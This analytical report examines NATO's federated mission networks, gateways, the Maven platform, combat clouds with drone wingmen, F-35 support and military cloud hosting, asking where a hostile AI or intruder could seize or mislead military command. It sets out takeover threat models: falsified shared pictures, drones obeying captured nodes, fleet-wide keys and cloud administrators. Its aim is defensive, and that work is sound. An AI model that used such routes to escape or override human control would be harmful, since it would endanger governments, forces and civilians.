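A separate German copy of Delta would keep German and Ukrainian accounts apart, but the two armies would still need a way to pass data between the copies. NATO's 32 members have a similar problem, and their main solution is Federated Mission Networking (FMN), in which each country keeps its own network and connects it to the others using common rules. Since 2025 NATO's military headquarters have also worked on a single platform, their own version of Maven. Federation seems to keep some of the protection that separate systems might give, because every country still commands its own forces and can disconnect. A shared platform could weaken that protection even if every country keeps command of its forces and the right to disconnect.

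### How Afghanistan led to federation

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan grew from about 5,000 troops around Kabul to well over 100,000 from 48 countries by 2010. *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (2014), a RAND report for the US Army, describes the four main networks the force used: the Americans' secret network, an American network for coalition partners, NATO's secret network and another for the Afghan mission. The result was "fragmented mission command". The American coalition network and the mission's network did not begin to exchange email until 2006.

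One way to link such networks is a guard, a device that inspects data crossing from one network to another and blocks anything the rules do not allow. Guards work well on messages with a fixed format, but staff shared much of their most useful information in PDF and Word files, which guards could not filter properly. Participants at a 2008 conference in Qatar concluded that guards would ruin information sharing without reducing the risk much, and proposed moving everyone in the Afghan mission onto one secret network.

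General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the force, ordered this in 2010. According to AFCEA, the Afghanistan Mission Network consisted of a NATO core and national extensions, such as the American and British ones. It first carried email, chat, telephone and video, and later incident reports and the positions of friendly forces.

RAND found that the partners understood the situation better as a result. RAND relied on documents, interviews and visits, so the size of the gain is unknown. Colonel David McMorries, who ran communications in south-west Afghanistan, also said the network worked well. He said in AFCEA's *What Worked and What Caused Trouble in Afghanistan* that troops who went on to operations in Libya expected to find a similar network.

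Members of the coalition in Afghanistan had to relax security rules that slowed or prevented data sharing, and RAND expects later coalition networks to face the same trade-off. Some of the separation between their systems came from incompatible equipment. Much of it was deliberate, but the coalition gave that up too because troops needed the information.

### How a country joins

An American admiral said in Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network* that the US military did not want to "wait eight years" for the right network in the next crisis. NATO's governing council approved Federated Mission Networking (FMN) in January 2015 so that the standards would be ready before they were needed. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What is FMN?* (2023), participants are equal, remain responsible for their own resources and manage the connections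 where their networks meet.

The standards come in successive sets called spirals, which let members upgrade together. When operations in support of Ukraine started, the US Joint Staff used specifications from the second or third spiral, one of its officials told AFCEA. In June 2026, a NATO corps based in Greece was testing its systems against the fifth spiral, according to NRDC-GR (2026). Members have a strong incentive to keep up because NATO (2025) treats a failure to meet the standards as a shortfall that reduces a headquarters' ability to command its assigned forces.

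A country or organisation can take part at one of four levels, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking* defines by what the participant brings:

- a **Mission Network Element** has its own infrastructure and enough essential services to supply itself;
- a **Mission Network Extension** has its own infrastructure but may lack some essential services;
- a **Hosted User** cannot provide either and works on somebody else's network;
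- **Other Entities** stay outside the network and do not have to meet its standards.

In June 2025, after more than a year of preparation, ten Swedish soldiers and officials took equipment to a US Army base in Germany to connect Sweden's secret mission network to the American one. The process includes exchanging certificates (digital credentials by which computers recognise each other), linking user directories and aligning services (Coats, 2025, *Sweden Joins USAREUR-AF Mission Partner Network*). The link is meant for command and for coordinating artillery and other fire, as well as for sharing information. The US Army has made similar connections with forces from eight other countries, including Poland, Finland and Romania.

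### A position report crosses a gateway

NATO can put an information exchange gateway between two networks that have different owners or security rules. *Implementing Information Exchange Gateways*, by the security equipment vendor Forcepoint, lists the standard cases, which range from a link between NATO and a member's secret network to one between NATO and the public internet.

If a Czech battalion moves into a valley during a NATO operation, a German howitzer battery must know where it is to avoid shelling it. The battalion's software writes a position report in NATO's format for friendly forces, attaches a label with the report's secrecy level and sends it to a gateway at the edge of the Czech network. *Czech Army NATO Information Exchange Gateway*, by the supplier Deep Secure, describes the checks on such gateways. The equipment confirms that the sender and recipient are authorised,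 reads the label, accepts only agreed file types and searches for words that must not leave the network. It also checks that a position report has the right structure, which makes it harder to hide malicious code where a coordinate should be.

NATO also requires gateways between its secret network and mission networks to have intrusion detection and cryptographic services (NATO, 2021). If the report passes, it crosses NATO's network and enters the German one, perhaps through a second gateway, and the battalion appears on the battery's map.

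None of these checks establishes that the battalion is in the valley. An intruder who controls the battalion's software can send a false position from an authorised account, with a correct label and in the correct format. A gateway can therefore do a lot to stop leaks and malicious files, but very little to stop false data in a valid message.

Both sides also have to trust the gateway itself. NATO's *Summary of Requirements* for new gateways calls for a standard, centrally managed design to replace the prototypes between NATO's secret network and mission networks. A small team could then repair many gateways quickly. But an intruder who got into the central management system might be able to loosen the rules at all of them, which would be much harder if every gateway had its own administrators.

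### What CWIX tests

NATO tests these connections every June at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where engineers link national systems and check whether they can exchange data. In 2025, 40 countries ran more than 25,000 tests on 573 systems and other capabilities, according to the NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise* (2025).

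Sources give different test totals for NATO's largest interoperability exercise in 2026. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) counted more than 30,000 tests, while NCIA (2026), NATO's communications agency, counted more than 25,000. Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) gave the highest total, a day before the event ended. The sources may have counted different things, such as planned and completed tests.

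The more important missing number is the test success rate. Allied Command Transformation acknowledges that some systems worked as intended and others revealed problems, but its account of the 2026 event doesn't give the proportions. CWIX is probably worth the effort, because it is much better to find such problems at a test event in Poland than in a war. But without yearly success rates, outsiders can't tell whether allied systems are becoming more compatible. Tests of this kind also mainly check whether a message gets through, not whether it is genuine.

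### More partners, more ways in

When two armies exchange certificates and link their directories, each accepts identities the other has issued. This could spare a Swedish officer a second account and terminal. But an intruder using his stolen login may look like a legitimate ally to American servers, and the Americans depend on Swedish staff to notice the theft and cancel the login. A network with nine foreign partners is exposed to the least careful of them, although an intruder can see and do only what the Americans allow that partner's users. The first NGC2 prototype lacked such limits, so an intruder with any user's login could have reached everything on it.

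Ordinary malware has already spread in a coalition setting. McMorries said that Conficker, a worm that infects Windows computers, spread through the networks in his part of Afghanistan. A civilian on the staff had also connected personal Apple devices, against the rules. AFCEA's account does not link the two incidents, and it leaves out where the worm got in and what damage it did. Conficker was not designed to attack the coalition, so it is weak evidence about what a capable enemy could have done, but it does show that partners on joined networks can share an infection.

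Partners can also share defences. Under FMN's principles, participants should tell each other about vulnerabilities, which could help a small country that lacks the staff to find them. On the Afghan network, an American-led test programme reviewed upgrades before troops received them.

Federation doesn't require everyone to use the same software, but NATO's own sites are moving toward a common program. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control* (2025) reports that NATO is installing one company's land command program, SitaWare Headquarters, across its sites. NCIA is also merging several of NATO's secret networks into one environment for 32 locations, and plans to accept the finished system at the end of 2027. It expects the merger to strengthen cyber resilience and cut redundancy, though redundant networks, while they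 cost money, can also give a headquarters a backup.

### NATO buys Maven

NATO's version of Maven goes further by bringing data from many systems into one place. The alliance finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase took six months and had no competing bids. A NATO representative told Janes that forces from nine NATO countries were already using Maven.

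In June 2026 NATO's Maven Smart System met all the command's requirements and received approval to run on NATO's classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Staff use it to combine information from the alliance's command systems and plan operations. In an exercise that year, it automated the script of events and the moves of the opposing force. It can run AI models from different companies, including Mistral of France and Meta of the United States, so staff could check one model against another, as CNAS suggests.

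More than 10,000 people now use the system, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who oversees AI for NATO's Maven team, told the magazine that FMN had made "incremental, really hard progress" for a decade, whereas his own team reaches milestones in days or weeks. He is promoting his own project, but the difference is plausible because federation requires dozens of governments to agree on a standard and then adapt their equipment, while a platform's developers can write a translation for each system themselves.

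The two designs also protect data differently. In a federation, a country keeps its data on its own network and releases selected messages. NATO's Maven holds data from many owners together and applies each owner's conditions. Lubecke gave the example of an image that a country supplies on condition that it not be used for targeting. A tag on the image keeps it out of the targeting screens, so an officer cannot use it there by mistake. He argued that tagging data is safer than putting a wall around a database, since anyone who gets past the wall can reach everything.

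Tags have an advantage over gateways because a tag stays with an image, while a gateway has no control over an image it has let through. But every country's tags then depend on one platform to enforce them. The tags would probably be a serious obstacle to an attacker who took over an ordinary account, but one who took over the platform's administration might be able to switch off enforcement for everyone. The team behind NATO's Maven had eight members in 2026, led by two US Army officers, and plans to double in size.

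Colonel Arnel David, the team's director, said NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system because it owns the data, runs the servers and controls the updates. This addresses the fear that Palantir or Washington might read the data or turn the system off, but it does not settle whether staff can tell when a recommendation is wrong. Discussing the system with Janes, an admiral said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

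### What a national veto can stop

NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) lists members keeping command of their own assets among FMN's main benefits. This is a strong safeguard against a hostile AI that issues orders. An AI that had captured a NATO headquarters could not simply make the Polish army withdraw, because Polish officers would have to accept the order, and Warsaw could overrule it or cut the connection. Unlike incompatible message formats, national armies also have a reason to resist, which De Bruin found so important in her study of coups. They answer to different governments, and few would help to overthrow their own.

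Federated Mission Networking (FMN) protects the alliance better than it protects any single member, because it only separates countries from each other, and not the army, navy and air force within a country. If a hostile AI seized the French forces' command network, Germany could keep its units out of the AI's reach by disconnecting, but that would not help the French government.

Countries also differ in how well they could manage alone. A Mission Network Element can in principle leave the federation and keep its essential services, but a Hosted User that disconnects loses the network it works on. Even a well-equipped country that disconnects loses its allies' radar tracks and troop positions, which makes accidents between allies more likely. An attacker might therefore want countries to disconnect, and could try to frighten them into it with a small but visible break-in.

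The veto protects much less against bad advice. In July 2026 The Times reported on NATO's plans to watch Russian forces with Maven, which is supposed to raise an alarm if, for example, a Russian airborne division moves towards Estonia. Dagens' *Keeping taps on Putin* reports, citing Business Insider, that a "Kill Web" appears repeatedly in documents and would combine data from radars, ground sensors, cameras and satellites from Romania to Finland. The head of Palantir's British business said that in a war NATO would use its software to plan operations and hit targets, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*. These are second-hand reports and a seller's prediction, and they do not establish how much of the web exists.

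Suppose the plan succeeds and an AI inside the platform leaves the airborne division off the map. No alarm sounds, so no government receives a proposal to veto. If the AI instead reports a military movement that isn't happening, every government that relies on the shared picture sees the same false threat. Each can still refuse to act, but has no obvious reason to. To use its veto well, a government needs accurate information, and those that keep using their own satellites, radars and spies are far better placed to notice errors in the shared picture.

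Allied governments also need time to object. Lubecke wants machines to pass data directly to other machines, with people involved only "when they have to". Forces under missile attack may need this speed. But a government that has only a few seconds to object must in practice decide beforehand which actions to allow, and the effectiveness of its veto then depends on how well it foresaw the situation.

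Poland has chosen to run its own copy of Maven. On 27 November 2026 it signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, covering all branches of its armed forces. Poland will hold the servers and the encryption keys, and Palantir will have no remote access, according to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* (2026). If someone tampered with NATO's version, Polish officers might notice that theirs showed something different. They would be less likely to notice a flaw present in both versions, or a false report that NATO had passed to Poland.

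Several governments want an alternative to Palantir, mostly to avoid depending on an American company. Poland is developing two systems that could replace Maven. The Dutch army wants a European option by 2028, and France and Germany agreed in July to look into building their own software, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). These projects could also help against a hostile AI, but only if armies run the new systems alongside Maven instead of replacing it with a single European product.

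## Combat clouds for sixth-generation aircraft

Air forces want to extend this kind of sharing from headquarters to aircraft in flight. "Sixth-generation" is the industry's loose label for the fighters planned to follow the F-35. Their designers want each one to fly with drones and act as a hub in a combat cloud, a data network that links crewed aircraft, drones, satellites and ground stations. No Western country appears to have fielded such a network by late 2026. Publicly known flights have mostly involved a pilot or ground operator giving orders to a single drone.

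### A shot at a target the ship never saw

Suppose an enemy bomber far out at sea launches a cruise missile at a port. The missile flies 30 metres above the water at 900 km/h, and its route passes a frigate whose interceptors have a range well beyond 100 km. The frigate's radar is 20 metres above the sea, so the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can see a low object is roughly 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres. In this case it is about 41 km, which gives the crew less than three minutes to respond.

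With a combat cloud, the same defence might go as follows.

1. A satellite detects the heat of the launch and sends a rough position.
2. A fighter pilot, who keeps his own radar off so as not to reveal himself, tells his drones to search that stretch of sea. One of them finds the missile while it is still 200 km from the frigate.
3. Software recognises that the satellite and the drone have reported the same object, and sends one track to the fighter and the ship.
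4. The software works out that the frigate is best placed to fire, and proposes it.
5. The frigate's captain approves and launches an interceptor. The drone's updates guide it until its own sensor finds the missile.

The crew now has about 13 minutes instead of three, and can use the full range of a weapon it already carries. But if the drone has mistaken a low-flying friendly jet for a missile, the captain has nothing on his own radar to check the track against.

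A network of this kind has four main parts:

- data links, the radios that carry tracks and orders between aircraft, ships and satellites;
- shared processing, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture, on board the aircraft or on the ground;
- mission software, which turns an order such as "search this area" into turns, climbs and sensor settings;
- rules on who may command a drone, when control passes from one person to another, and who may approve a shot.

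An intruder in the combat cloud's shared processing could observe and mislead everyone who uses the shared tactical picture. To give orders to drones, the intruder would also have to satisfy the command rules or break into the mission software that applies them.

### Europe keeps the cloud and drops the fighter

France, Germany and Spain planned a combat cloud as part of their Future Combat Air System (FCAS), along with a new fighter and drones called remote carriers. In 2019 the French company Dassault agreed to lead work on the fighter, while Airbus took the remote carriers and the cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. The two companies then fought over management, division of work and intellectual property. After Spain joined, Airbus represented the industries of two of the three countries, and Dassault insisted on effective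 control of the fighter. France also needed a jet that could land on an aircraft carrier and carry nuclear weapons, while Germany needed neither capability.

France and Germany gave up the joint fighter in June 2026, before a demonstrator had flown. The head of the French air force, General Jérôme Bellanger, told parliament in October that France would build its own fighter, to fly conventional missions by 2040. He said France must "absolutely continue" working with Germany and others on the combat cloud, and that he and his German counterpart both want common requirements for it, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). Germany plans to decide how to proceed in early 2027. Its options include an Airbus-led fighter project and the rival programme of Britain, Italy and Japan.

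The cloud therefore has to connect aircraft that different companies design for different governments. This makes it harder to build, since engineers can't count on identical computers and radios at each end. These differences may also make the cloud safer, because a French and a German fighter are less likely to share a flaw, and each government can decide which messages its own aircraft will act on. France has a particular reason to be strict because its new jet is due to carry a nuclear missile. The result could resemble NATO's federated networks, with national aircraft in place of national headquarters, though nobody has published a design.

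### The British, Italian and Japanese programme

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) aims to put a fighter into service in 2035. Edgewing, a joint venture of BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company, leads the work. In July 2026 it received a £4.6 billion contract for 18 months of design and engineering, which does not cover production aircraft, according to 24 Канал's *Британія, Італія та Японія виділили 4,6 мільярда фунтів на винищувач шостого покоління*. The partners want the fighter to control other aircraft, some of them uncrewed, but have not announced which drones it will control or how pilots will command them.

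No aircraft built for GCAP has flown. BAE Systems is assembling a demonstrator in Britain, and its first flights are planned for late 2027 (البيان's *3 دول و6 مليارات دولار.. تحرك غامض يكشف مقاتلات المستقبل* (2026)). Britain proposed in October that Germany join the programme, but Berlin stressed that it had not made even a preliminary choice (Le Journal de l'Aviation's *GCAP : Londres propose à l’Allemagne de rejoindre le programme d’avion de combat* (2026)).

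Edgewing will remain responsible for the design throughout the aircraft's service life, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme*. That should spare the three air forces the disputes that ended the Franco-German fighter. It also means all three will probably depend on one organisation for changes to the aircraft decades after the first delivery.

### What the Americans have flown

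The American counterpart pairs a crewed fighter, Boeing's F-47, with drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The F-47 has not flown yet. Full-scale demonstrators have flown in secret for years, and Boeing is building the first F-47 for a flight in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *F-47 test plans take shape at Edwards ahead of 2028 flight*, which draws on The War Zone. The Air Force hopes to field the fighter in the early 2030s.

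The drones are much further along. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flight tests in 2025. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both into production, with at least 150 due by the end of the decade. Each will cost less than about $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The service eventually wants about 1,000 to accompany the F-35A, the F-22 and the F-47. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April, and the type was grounded for about six weeks until it received a software fix.

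On 15 July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A drone had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The drone fired a real missile at a digital target, so the test showed that it can release a weapon on command but gave little evidence about whether it can find a target. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight with broad tactical orders, which software on the drone turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat (Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

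In publicly disclosed tests, one fighter has commanded one production-bound drone, and one such drone has fired at a simulated target. The Air Force has not described a flight that included a satellite or a ship, as in the frigate example. According to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, the Air Force must still settle the limits of the drones' autonomy and how pilots authorise weapons before front-line squadrons can use them. It must also find out how the drones behave under electronic interference or with no link.

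### Orders with no crew to refuse them

These drones are closer to the machines in Forethought's coup scenarios than anything else armed forces are connecting. If somebody sends a squadron of crewed jets a false order to bomb a friendly port, a dozen or more pilots receive it, and any of them can ask for confirmation, tell the others or turn round. A drone will follow the same order if it passes the software's programmed checks, even when there is no plausible reason to bomb the port.

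The way pilots command these drones makes a captured node even more useful to an intruder. The drones respond to what Aerospace America calls "intent-based commands", so one operator can manage several while concentrating on tactics. Fighter pilots need this because they can't fly four other aircraft as well as their own. But it would also let an intruder direct the drones without knowing how to fly a jet or sending a constant stream of corrections that somebody might notice.

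A force of air combat drones could keep loyalist aircraft on the ground or shoot them down. That may be all that coup plotters need from an air force, even though the drones can't occupy a ministry.

Several things limit how far a hostile node could get.

The first is human control over weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White says the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot makes the decision and the software carries out the steps. But how much the software decides depends on how wide the parameters are. It has little to decide if the pilot has picked out one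 aircraft as the target, but if the pilot permits it to fire at anything hostile in a box 50 km wide, it must determine what counts as hostile.

The promise also binds people more than machines. A drone can't directly verify that a human pressed the button. It receives a message, which a compromised tablet in the cockpit might also send. A separate physical weapons switch that the tablet's software can't operate would be a much stronger barrier. The Air Force has not published how its aircraft handle weapons authorization.

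Rules programmed into the drone could also help. Before take-off, crews could load areas where it may not fire, a list of permitted targets, or a time after which it must return. These limits would hold even against commands from a pilot's valid account, provided that the mission software can't rewrite them. If the same program plans the attack and enforces the limits, whoever controls that program controls both. A simple computer between the mission software and the weapon, able only to block a shot, would be harder to corrupt, though it would sometimes block one that a pilot badly needed.

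Distance protects a drone in flight because aircraft avoiding detection tend to use weak or narrow radio beams, which an intruder on another continent can't easily connect to. In one test, an F-22 pilot steered an MQ-20, an older drone, from a tablet over dedicated data links and radios made by L3Harris, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*. To take control of that drone, an outsider would have had to compromise the fighter, the radios or the software beforehand.

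But the purpose of a combat cloud is to pass data further than one pair of radios can reach. Control doesn't always come from a nearby fighter even now. In February 2026 a YFQ-42A carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Every relay that lets a distant headquarters redirect drones in an emergency gives an intruder in that headquarters a longer arm. (A drone that loses its links altogether is a different problem, and belongs with jamming.)

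The need for ground crews may be the most reliable limit on what a hostile AI could do with combat drones. Somebody has to fuel a drone, load its missiles and tow it to the runway. The AI could therefore use only the aircraft that were already armed and ready, unless it also persuaded the crews that the mission was genuine. This makes keeping missiles in storage in peacetime a safeguard, although it slows the response to a surprise attack.

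### One set of interfaces for every drone

Until recently, the company that built a military drone usually also wrote the software that flew it, so drones from different companies would have understood different sets of commands. For the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force buys the aircraft and the mission software separately. Both must conform to its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned common design for how the parts of a system fit together. A-GRA lets mission software from one company run on another company's aircraft.

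The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) calls the architecture a "universal standard" that prevents dependence on any single supplier. In February 2026 the Air Force was flying Collins software on the General Atomics drone and Shield AI software on Anduril's. Later that month Anduril said its YFQ-44A had switched software in flight, from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice, and repeated the same test points (DroneXL, 2026).

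The Air Force can choose which company's software flies its drones, which is good for security to the extent that it uses that freedom. It could fly half its drones with one company's software and half with another's, so that a hidden fault or aim in one program would not affect the whole fleet. If investigators distrusted a program, squadrons could replace it without scrapping the aircraft. CNAS's proposal that one developer's model check another's would also be fairly easy to carry out, because both models could work from the same inputs.

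The same standard gives every airframe one form of command, so an intruder who has learned to write an order for a General Atomics drone can also write one for an Anduril drone. The standard extends beyond those two aircraft. When an F-22 directed an MQ-20 in a test that became public in February, the fighter carried the government's reference autonomy software (The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026)). An Air Force official praised the architecture because it lets the service "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet". An attacker who could insert his own tactics into the architecture could spread them across the fleet in the same way.

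The shared command format is probably less dangerous than shared cryptographic keys would be. Knowing the format does not authorize anyone to issue orders, and keeping a different secret format for each supplier is a poor substitute for authenticating the sender. If each squadron's drones accept only that squadron's keys, someone who steals one set can command only that squadron's drones. If the whole fleet accepts the same keys, one stolen set works on every drone, and having two kinds of airframe offers almost no protection. Public descriptions of the architecture do not cover how keys are divided across the fleet.

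The Air Force's choice of suppliers may matter more than the format. It has six companies under contract for mission software and is paying three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete. It plans to pick one primary provider for the first batch of drones by summer 2027, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Software from a single provider is easier to test, train with and maintain, but every drone would then run the same program, including any hidden fault or aim. The Air Force can still buy licences from the other five for six years, so it could run a second program on part of the fleet if it were willing to pay.

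### The F-35's support network

The multinational F-35 fleet already depends on one support network. More than a dozen countries fly the aircraft or have ordered it, and Germany has begun to receive its first, according to Defense News.

The F-35 relies on two outside sources of data. A logistics system, originally called ALIS, keeps each jet's maintenance records, orders spare parts and shows ground crews whether the jet is fit to fly. Mission data files help the aircraft recognise the radars and other signals it may meet. Laboratories in the United States, some with staff from allied countries, prepare these files. Because the work is shared, a small air force does not have to collect signals across half the world or run its own supply chain.

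GAO found serious weaknesses in the logistics system. In 2016 it warned that data from the whole American fleet passed through one entry point and one main operating unit, neither with a backup, so a failure of either could take the fleet offline. In 2020 it reported that missing or wrong electronic records caused the system to signal that jets should stay grounded when mechanics knew they could fly. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds. Also in 2020, the Pentagon announced a replacement, ODIN, which it has introduced in stages. The audits describe the older system and are better evidence of accidental failure than of what an attacker could do.

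In March 2025 Europeans argued publicly over whether Washington could switch off its allies' F-35s remotely. The American office that runs the programme denied that any "kill switch" exists, and no public evidence of one has emerged. Outsiders can't fully check the denial, because most buyers have no access to the aircraft's source code. But Washington would hardly need a switch, because it could withhold spare parts, software and mission data. An ally's jets would keep flying at first, but fewer would be fit to fly each month, and those would be less able to recognise new threats.

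That power could disable the jet, but only slowly. A corrupted mission data file could also mislead, for example by labelling a friendly radar as hostile. Neither would let an intruder fly the jet, because it has a pilot on board. A similar support network for drones would be more dangerous, because its updates could replace the software that flies them. The Air Force could reduce the risk by keeping part of the fleet on the previous version for some weeks after each update, though those drones would also have to wait for urgent software fixes.

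## Commercial clouds that host military work

An air force that flies the F-35 depends on an outside organisation for software and mission data, but command software often depends on outsiders even more directly, because it runs on a commercial company's computers. A hyperscale cloud is computing rented from one of the few companies that run very large data centres. The Pentagon rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Their staff have no authority to order a strike, but they maintain the computers that run the programs officers use to plan one. A cloud company's administrator, or an AI agent doing an administrator's job, might therefore be able to tamper with those programs or stop them.

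### How a cloud company hosts secrets

A customer who rents a computer in a cloud usually gets a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one. A program called a hypervisor splits the physical computer into these shares and keeps them apart. The military's administrators manage what runs inside their virtual machines, while the provider's administrators run the hypervisor, the disks, the network and the power. An administrator with the right permissions can use the cloud's management plane to start, stop, copy or delete a virtual machine remotely.

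The Pentagon sorts cloud services into impact levels, according to how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's computing and networks agency, sets the rules for each level in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists which of its regions (groups of data centres run as one unit) are approved for each level.

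| Level | Data | Amazon regions with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | US East, US West, GovCloud |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that directly supports operations | GovCloud |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | GovCloud |
| 6 | Classified data up to secret | Secret Region |

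At Level 2, the military may share a cloud with the general public and reach it over the internet. Level 6 needs dedicated infrastructure at every site, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*. Second Front, a company that helps software firms sell to the military, describes this infrastructure as physically separate from unclassified systems and run by American citizens with secret clearances. But only software separates the federal customers within it, so Army and Navy programs that used to run on different servers in different buildings may now share hardware and administrators. A Level 6 cloud therefore protects strongly against intruders from the internet, but it separates the military services less than the old arrangement did.

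Approval at Level 5 or 6 requires strong protection against leaks and tampering, but DISA checks a service's availability only against a general federal baseline. A military customer that needs its software to keep running under attack has to write that requirement into the contract.

Providers encrypt the data they store. The customer can often choose whether to let the provider hold the keys or to keep them in a tamper-resistant device, either in the provider's data centre or on the customer's premises. However, most programs can't work on encrypted data, so they decrypt it in memory, where somebody who controls the hypervisor may be able to read it. Some newer processors also encrypt a virtual machine's memory, which shifts much of the trust from the cloud company to the chip maker.

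A disconnected cloud is more isolated than a separate region, because the provider's equipment and software are in the customer's own building and need no link to the provider. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency announced a contract for a disconnected version of Google's cloud to serve the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland. Google can't access such a system from its own network, so somebody has to carry each update in. This lets the customer test updates before installing them, but it also delays urgent repairs.

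### The Pentagon's contract and the case for it

In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft alone for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 (Demarest, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*, 2022). The four companies compete for each order. Orders have passed $3.9 billion of a $9 billion ceiling, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*.

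DISA began seeking bids for a successor contract on 8 September 2026. The contract could be worth $21.6 billion over ten years, and only American hyperscale companies may compete, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. Smaller providers will have a separate contract. MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access* gives the last quarter of fiscal year 2027 as the target for the main award.

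Officers have sound reasons to want military work hosted on commercial clouds. A military that runs its own servers must find and patch every one of them, whereas a cloud company can repair a flaw across all its servers and employs specialists to look for more. A headquarters can also rent thousands of processors for a week to run an AI model, instead of buying enough for its busiest day.

Ukraine's experience in 2022 supports a further argument, that data copied to a cloud can survive the destruction of the building it came from. A week before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament passed a law that let state bodies keep their data in commercial clouds. Amazon sent portable storage devices and later said it had helped move more than ten petabytes of data. Microsoft reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a government data centre, but that the government kept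 working because it had moved its systems to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Both companies sell cloud services, so neither account is independent. Still, a strike on a data centre in Ukraine doesn't destroy copies held abroad, which is also one reason Delta runs outside the country.

Using four suppliers instead of one should limit the damage if any one of them fails. In June 2026 the US Navy listed fewer "single point dependencies" among the benefits of its JWCC orders, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026). The force as a whole does benefit, because a hostile administrator at Microsoft can't touch programs that run at Oracle. But a program that runs at only one company is no safer unless the military has prepared a copy at another. Two applications from different sellers may also run on the same cloud. DISA gives the example of one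 company's software running on a second company's infrastructure in a third company's data centre.

### One stolen key and 22 organisations

When a user logs in to a cloud, its identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to other services. The system signs the token with a secret key, and those services accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other users without knowing their passwords.

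In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to break into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and those of more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

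The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own keys. Customers asked for a common service that listed both sets of keys, and Microsoft built it without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell the two sets apart. Some applications, including email, then accepted a consumer key for an organisation's account, and nobody noticed that the barrier between the two systems was gone. With the stolen key, the group could get into essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world.

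Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft but still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key when the Board published its report.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert its own security staff had written. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence. The staff contacted Microsoft on 16 June, and the company invalidated the key on 24 June. Because the service was centralised, one key had opened every victim's mailbox, and invalidating it seems to have shut the hackers out of all of them at once. A single fix would have been impossible if each victim had run a separate server with its own flaw.

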